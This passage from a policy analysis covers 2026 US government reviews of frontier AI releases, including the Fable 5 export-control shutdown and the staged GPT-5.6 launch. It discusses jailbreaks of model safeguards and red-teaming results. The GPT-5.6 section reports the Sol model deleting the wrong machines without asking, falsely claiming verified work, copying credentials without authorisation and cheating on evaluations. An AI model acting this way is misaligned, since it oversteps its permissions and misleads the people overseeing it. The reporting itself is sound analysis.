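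Officials have reasonable grounds for keeping the tests secret. If officials published the benchmark, attackers would learn which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. Companies also need to know that officials won't leak details of their unreleased products. But these reasons don't explain why the definition of a covered model, the order of the steps or the criteria for choosing partners must stay secret.

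In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. Five Democratic senators had already asked for the standards officials use to evaluate models, 高 reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that helped lead the letter, had argued for publication on public-interest grounds in August: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

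Accounts differ on how closed the process was. Forlini's sources said various smaller companies attended the August meeting, while Stan cites reporting that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, even the largest companies had not seen the details before that meeting, although three of them had commented on a draft. Those three may have seen only an early version.

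The claim that secrecy helps large firms is partly right. Most small developers have no model near the threshold, so the rules don't apply to them yet, and avoiding a 30-day review is an advantage. But secrecy hurts a smaller company that gets close to the frontier. It would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a chance to shape the rules and can plan around them.

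The choice of trusted partners probably matters more. A bank or security company that gets a model weeks before its competitors has an advantage over them, and nobody outside the process knows how to qualify. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether other governments could be trusted partners, and Conner asks in Lawfare whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them at all. The answer is particularly important to Britain because the US has asked developers to test in the US first.

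### What a test of cyber ability leaves out

Section 3 provides only for a benchmark of cyber ability. The International AI Safety Report, which Conner cites, divides the risks of frontier models into misuse, malfunction (which includes loss of control) and wider effects on society. A cyber benchmark covers one kind of misuse. It doesn't test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, or how the model behaves when it works alone.

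The Hugging Face break-in shows why the second omission matters. A cyber benchmark could have shown beforehand that OpenAI's models were capable of the break-in, but not that they would carry it out unasked. Two models with the same score may behave very differently when a restriction blocks them, yet both would fall on the same side of the order's threshold.

Cyber ability and autonomy overlap somewhat, since a model that can finish a long attack without help is autonomous in at least one sense. Cyber ability is also easier to measure than unwanted behaviour, which may appear only in certain settings. Starting with cyber ability was defensible for an order that officials drafted in the weeks after Mythos. The reported phrase "national security risks" might let officials consider biology or autonomy too, but people outside the government cannot tell without a definition.

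The administration has since taken up these other risks elsewhere. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a vice chair, is to build a system through which developers give early warning of breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. The September accord also commits companies to monitoring alignment, meaning whether their models behave as intended. None of these measures has any reported effect on which models are covered or how long a review lasts.

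### Proposed repairs

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the voluntary design and change two parts of it. It mainly objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody else with the right expertise could catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These non-profit bodies, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

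Under the second proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that contains CAISI, would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A water company, for example, could then see whether it qualified, and outsiders could see if officials chose a partner that did not meet the criteria.

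Publishing the criteria looks like the easier improvement, because it would reveal nothing about the benchmark. The outside assessors would be independent of the developers but much less so of the government, because several depend on contracts from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They might well catch technical errors in the tests, but they would struggle to resist a decision made for political reasons. The Federation admits that another assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable. Because a review can last at most 30 days, the assessors would need to do most of their work on the benchmark, before any model arrives.

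Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would go further. She told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. That would take an act of Congress, but the president could adopt both of the Federation's changes without one.

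## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: withdrawn three days after launch and restored nineteen days later

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department put export controls on both, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers worldwide. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

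### From launch to shutdown

According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable 5 would come out on 9 June, and officials did not object. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also lists the US government and UK AISI among the groups that spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch. No American office had the job of approving models, so "cleared" is too strong when CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, describes the model as "reviewed and cleared" by the government.

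Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

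Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Either way, Anthropic had less than a day to respond. It argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. The Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

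Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then lifted the controls in two steps.

| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Everyone | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | First Commerce letter | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Second letter | No customers | More than 100 listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Third letter ends the controls | No customers until the next day | Listed US organisations |
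| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access | Everyone, through Anthropic's own services | Listed US organisations, with other partners to follow |

Fable 5 was therefore offline for 19 days. Some accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), give 18 days because their count ends on 30 June. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore those services as quickly as possible.

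Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. Commerce could name its users in advance, which it could not do for a public product. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list of users included major companies and government agencies. The second letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

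### Why everyone lost access

The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, a company incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The letter did not require a shutdown, and on paper Americans in the United States could have kept using both models.

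Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Location doesn't establish nationality, because a French engineer working in Texas on a temporary visa is a foreign person. The requirement took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties, so relying on a rough check would have been a serious legal risk. Anthropic had already blocked users in adversary countries, according to Axios. The rule therefore mostly shut out people in allied countries or already living in the United States.

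The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this might have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Officials can't have been very surprised by the worldwide shutdown, because they had asked Anthropic to take both models down a few hours earlier. The licence requirement led to the result they had asked for.

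### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter is private and takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter was unusual because it covered every foreigner.

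The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second ground odd, because the letter applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

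The first ground has a procedural problem. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act attaches to such controls. This was one of twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer does not settle whether the statute required a review for this kind of control.

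It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in California gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats them as sent to China. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends a request and receives an answer, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the servers.

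Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

- The model's weights are the best fit, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who can reach them, not ordinary users.
- Some of the model's answers might also qualify, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and these include tools for cyberattacks. This would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers.
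- Access to the running model is the weakest fit, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online.

The Harvard essay also questions the theory about answers. Lutnick's letter named the models but no particular outputs, and it did not identify any controlled items that the outputs would help build. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access alone to a technology is not a release.

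Commerce's own past advice weakens its case for treating remote access as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export law, which suggests that its members thought BIS could not yet control it.

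Commerce's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this to its models. If answers can be used to copy some of a model's abilities, access gives away part of the technology. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from them. This is a good response, but it is weaker if distilling a model is much easier than reconstructing source code.

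Commerce had a reasonable case for controlling the weights but a poor one for controlling ordinary use, which accounted for nearly everything it stopped. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Lawyers who wrote after reading the letter were more doubtful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground".

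Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, which made the request largely moot.

BIS has since made a rule on remote access to chips. From 19 November 2026, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The licence requirement applies to the chips themselves, so the rule does not depend on treating remote use as an export. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention hosted models, so Commerce could send another letter like June's, with the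 same legal weaknesses.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest.

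Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, makes Kimi K2.7, so an export control that kept Fable 5 from foreigners could not deny China an ability that Kimi K2.7 already had.

Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, read a copy of the Amazon report that she got from Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, spoke with technical staff involved and also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, but the number of signatures is weak evidence about the report because most of the signers had probably not read it.

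Anthropic's first public account was also incomplete. On 12 June the company described a demonstration that found a few minor, known flaws, but it did not mention exploit code. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on the model's willingness to write such code, which they called "proofs of concept". Defenders use proofs of concept to confirm that a flaw is real, but attackers can build on them.

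The comparison with weaker models shows that the examples in the report needed no special ability, but it leaves open what the same technique would produce against harder targets, where the model underlying Fable 5 is far stronger than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, though its post gives no results for such targets.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

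Much of the dispute was over what kind of jailbreak Amazon had found. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them, and nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June. Anthropic classes all the jailbreaks reported by then, including Amazon's, as minor.

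A developer that sets a wide margin blocks more harmless requests, which gives testers more ways to get past the block without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic's caution therefore made a report like Amazon's more likely. An official who hears only that someone has bypassed the safeguards can't tell whether the person got the model to debug code or to produce a working attack on a bank.

### Scoring the Amazon jailbreak

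Anthropic proposed a severity score so that developers and governments could tell such cases apart, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The score has four criteria, and the law firm Spencer Fane compares it to the system that security teams already use to rate software flaws. Anthropic has not published a rating of the Amazon finding, but the known facts suggest roughly the following.

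| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do much more than with existing tools | Low, because weaker public models did the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different offensive tasks | Low, because the report covered a few related tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes little skill or effort | Medium, because the prompting was simple but a real attack would take further work |
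| Discoverability | Anyone can easily get hold of the technique | Medium, because it was not public but researchers found it within about two days of launch |

The finding's overall score depends on how the formula combines the criteria, which Anthropic had not disclosed. Adding them would give a middling score. Multiplying them, or treating capability gain as a precondition, would make the finding minor. These last two methods make more sense, because a technique that is easy to find and use does little damage if it gives attackers nothing new.

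Anthropic and the government disagreed about the first criterion, so the score would not have settled their argument in June, but it would have shown them what to test. Running the same tasks on other models takes days at most, and officials could have done it before they acted.

Anthropic designed the score during a dispute in which its main defence was capability gain, so other developers and governments have reason to check how much weight the score gives that criterion. The score also measures gain against the tools already available, so the same jailbreak will score lower each year as public models improve, even if attackers can do more damage with it than before. A government concerned with total harm may prefer a fixed standard.

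### How the suspension ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build these. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that there is never a permanent, foolproof fix.

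Commerce eventually accepted much less. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and users had already complained that the safeguards were too broad. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would handle a new one.

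According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, it is awkward for Commerce, because the old safeguards were the ones in place on 12 June. In July, Kessler named CAISI as the body responsible for assessing such models. Commerce may have acted before its own experts had finished examining the problem.

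In return for lifting the controls, Lutnick listed three undertakings by Anthropic in his letter of 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarises them as detecting and addressing security risks, cooperating on protocols for current and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement sets out four commitments in more detail:

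- It will give government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes.
- It will set up teams and reserve computing power for joint research with the government.
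- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it says the commitments combine existing work with new proposals. The first commitment matters most for release dates, but unlike Executive Order 14409, it sets no limit on how long the tests may take.

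None of the four gives officials a formal veto. But Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to launch a model if government testers objected.

Anthropic had other reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that it had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and investors could see that the government was able to switch off the company's best products. Winning in court might have taken months, and Anthropic would have been without Fable 5 for much of that time.

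### The government's reasons and the claim of political motive

Officials gave two main reasons for the controls. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In public, officials talked more about the jailbreak and Anthropic's reaction to it. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. A senior official spoke to Lawrence of the company's "recklessness" (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

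The jailbreak explains the timing of the controls, but not why they also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 users already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards made no difference to them. Officials may have treated the two as one model, but they also had an older worry about Mythos that fits an export control better.

Herrera and Nolan describe this worry, citing The Washington Post. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get Mythos, and the administration approved the list. The company later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. The National Security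 Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

This background makes Kessler's testimony easier to believe. He told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Commerce could hardly have done a serious evaluation in the one day between Jassy's call and the letter, but it could have drawn on several weeks of concern about Mythos. If it did, the Amazon report prompted a step that some officials already wanted.

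Many critics accept that the government might sometimes need to stop a model but object to how it did so here. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the administration passed over its own ten-day-old voluntary framework for "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating such risks and no proportionate remedies. Officials could have taken a smaller step in June by giving Anthropic a week to block the technique, which is roughly what they settled for in the end.

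Others suspect a political motive. The Pentagon had applied its supply-chain label to Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the two were still in court. Sacks had earlier called the company "woke". After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration had often weakened export controls elsewhere while making "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic".

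There is also evidence against this explanation. Amazon, which raised the alarm, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to want Anthropic's best product offline. Sacks wrote that weekend that the issue "should be easily resolved", and Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. OpenAI had better relations with the White House, yet it accepted limits on GPT-5.6 the day Mythos 5 returned.

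An official also told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This reason has some merit. Weaker models could match what Amazon got out of Fable 5, but a hole in the safeguards matters more when the model behind them is stronger.

Most likely, officials were genuinely worried, mainly about Mythos reaching China, and acted on a jailbreak report that did not show much danger by itself. The earlier feud probably made them quicker to read Anthropic's objections as arrogance. No published evidence shows that they would have left the models alone if the two sides had been on good terms.

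## GPT-5.6: a release held to approved customers for thirteen days

On 26 June 2026, the day Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Everyone else waited until 9 July. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. Officials asked OpenAI to limit the release, and it agreed. Unlike Anthropic, it received no legal order.

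### The request

OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month by then, and Altman had held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). These contacts began before Fable 5 went offline on 12 June, so they were not a reaction to that.

Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick also spoke to Altman on Wednesday 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer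 treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* goes further, reporting that Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without the agencies' approval. If that is right, "request" understates the pressure on OpenAI, since Lutnick had forced a competitor's models offline twelve days earlier.

Officials had no agreed procedure, because the framework under the June order was not due until August. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) describes growing confusion in the industry about what the government wanted to review. Axios reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

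### How customers got approval

Accounts of the approval process differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with officials, while Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives the company's description, which is the most useful: OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. Officials could therefore object to a customer, but they probably did not draw up the list themselves, although the word "handpicked" in Tom's Hardware suggests that they did.

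OpenAI expected to add more companies in the second week, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* still put the number of companies at about 20 when it reported the end of the restrictions. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reports that on 7 July OpenAI announced the public launch and began expanding the preview globally. The tightest limits therefore lasted about eleven days.

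### Why OpenAI judged the model below "Critical"

Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results support that description. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test called ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each step towards a working attack.

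OpenAI still placed Sol at "High" in cybersecurity, below "Critical". The most important evidence came from VulnLMP, a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The model spent days looking for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. It found credible flaws and built parts of exploits but never produced a complete working exploit by itself. Its main weakness was in judging which leads deserved more effort.

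This is reasonable evidence, but OpenAI acknowledges that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Better tools or a longer run might have produced the missing exploit. In outside testing, however, the security firm Irregular found Sol only equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products.

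The UK AI Security Institute measured a larger gain. Sol finished the institute's 32-step simulated attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5 and three for Mythos Preview in April. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone first gave it access and told it to attack. OpenAI published this result only at general release, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The result is consistent with the "High" rating, because the simulated network had no active defences and "Critical" requires success against well-defended targets. But many organisations also have weak security, and a model well below "Critical" can still be dangerous to them.

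OpenAI's rating also did nothing to prevent the restrictions, although its own framework allows the public release of a "High" model with sufficient safeguards.

### 700,000 GPU-hours of attacks on the safeguards

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks through automated red-teaming, in which software generates attacks on a model's safeguards. That is equivalent to running 1,000 GPUs for about 29 days.

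OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of security tasks Anthropic had also used for Mythos Preview. With blocking off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the early safeguards on, an attacker could still complete 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that figure fell to zero.

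The zero applies only to that attack. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and some worked for long tasks such as exploit development. The institute had advantages that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

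The administration does not appear to have held GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 to the same standard for safeguards. In June, Commerce took Fable 5 offline after a jailbreak that Anthropic classed as minor. Less than a month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with no objection from the administration, although testers had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference, and nobody has reported whether American officials saw the British results.

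### Unrequested actions and fabricated results

The preview card also disclosed that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things its users had not asked for.

OpenAI measured this by having both models continue records of coding work from inside the company, starting from the same points and using simulated tools. An automated monitor graded their actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without approval. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI saw no level 4 cases, in which the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

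The company gave three examples from internal use:

- A user told Sol to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working files.
- Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not.
- When a job could not read its files, Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without authorisation.

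OpenAI suspects that greater persistence is part of the cause. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle completes more tasks, but it also tries more things that nobody approved. METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks that models can complete alone, detected so much cheating by Sol that it did not consider its usual measurement reliable.

There is no public evidence that officials raised any of this. The source who spoke to Axios mentioned capability and adequate safeguards. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) links the officials' concern to models' ability to find software flaws that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit. The Next Web also lists biology as a concern. None of these accounts mentions unrequested actions or fabricated results, and the July card repeats the June findings on these behaviors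 without any sign of a new test or fix. Officials may have asked about these behaviors in private, but their known concerns were about what people could do with the model.

UK AISI found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. However, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in the cyber tests, slightly less often than GPT-5.5. During one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

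By early August, US agencies could use GPT-5.6 through a government-authorised version of ChatGPT. Kelley (2026) notes in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that this was weeks after one of the models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack.

### What happened during the thirteen days

CAISI ran additional tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Neither organization has published what CAISI tested or found.

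Other testing overlapped with the preview. Four private red-teaming organisations had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June and continued for more than a month. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the public launch. The company also wanted to learn from the first customers' use how often its safeguards interrupted legitimate work. UK AISI's results first appeared in July, but OpenAI did not date the individual rounds of testing, so some may have taken place before the preview.

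The two system cards give the best public record of what changed.

| Subject | Card of 26 June | Card of 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber rating | High, below Critical | High, below Critical |
| OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general availability |
| Risky cyber test cases that the monitoring system flagged | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Unrequested actions | More frequent than with GPT-5.5 | Same findings |
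| UK AISI results | None | Cyber ability, behaviour and jailbreaks |
| CAISI results | None | None |

We can conclude little from the small fall in the third row, which neither card explains and which could be noise. The July card also reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. We can't attribute this to the government's review, because OpenAI gives no matching figure for the preview version.

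Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Bessent but gave no details, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that he also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". He had good reason to be polite about officials who would review his next model, so without a list of the changes it is hard to judge how much the review improved GPT-5.6.

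Accounts differ on whether the government cleared the release. Axios' source said on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* also reports the White House's position that it neither approved nor disapproved the release.

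Both sides may be describing the same event. No law required OpenAI to wait, so officials had no permit to issue. But OpenAI had said in June that the government supported a wider launch if the extra tests raised no concerns. The clearance was most likely an informal message that officials had finished testing and would not object. No letter, test report or list of conditions has been published. Anthropic, by contrast, received letters from the Commerce Department that its lawyers could read and challenge.

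### OpenAI's objection to government access

On the day it complied, OpenAI publicly objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits because it considered them the best route to a wide release within weeks.

The point about defenders has some merit, because OpenAI's tests suggest that Sol is better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. If so, a delay harms defenders more than attackers. But the evidence for this is largely Sol's failures against well-defended targets. Those failures are less reassuring for a small company with poor security, which may also take longer to install the fixes that defenders produce.

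OpenAI accepted a staged release in principle. In its post, it cites the limits of benchmarks and the jump in Sol's abilities as reasons for a "phased release", and it still reserves the most sensitive cyber and biology functions for vetted users. It disagreed with the government about who chooses the first customers and who decides when the stage ends.

A staged release is useful mainly because it gives specialists time to look for weaknesses before criminals get access. Trusted customers are unlikely to find many jailbreaks themselves, because they have little reason to attack the safeguards. UK AISI did find serious weaknesses, but waiting has limits, because the institute was still finding universal jailbreaks in its latest round.

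Approving each customer individually adds much less safety and allows the favouritism that Conner fears. Officials could have had nearly all the safety benefit by agreeing on an end date and a public description of eligible customers, then letting OpenAI choose the customers.

Making the process a default would also give CAISI more work. Its operating budget is $15 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out the administration's AI plan. OpenAI's experts spent days in Washington for one review. If several models needed review at once, some could have to wait, making a short preview longer.

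The wait also put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage. The Next Web points out that rivals could pursue business customers while OpenAI could serve only about 20 partners. The disadvantage was smaller at first because Fable 5 was offline when the preview began, but Fable 5 returned to the public eight days before GPT-5.6's public release.

### Did early disclosure change the date?

The preview lasted thirteen days. The general release was delayed by that long only if OpenAI had planned it for 26 June, and the company never published a planned date.

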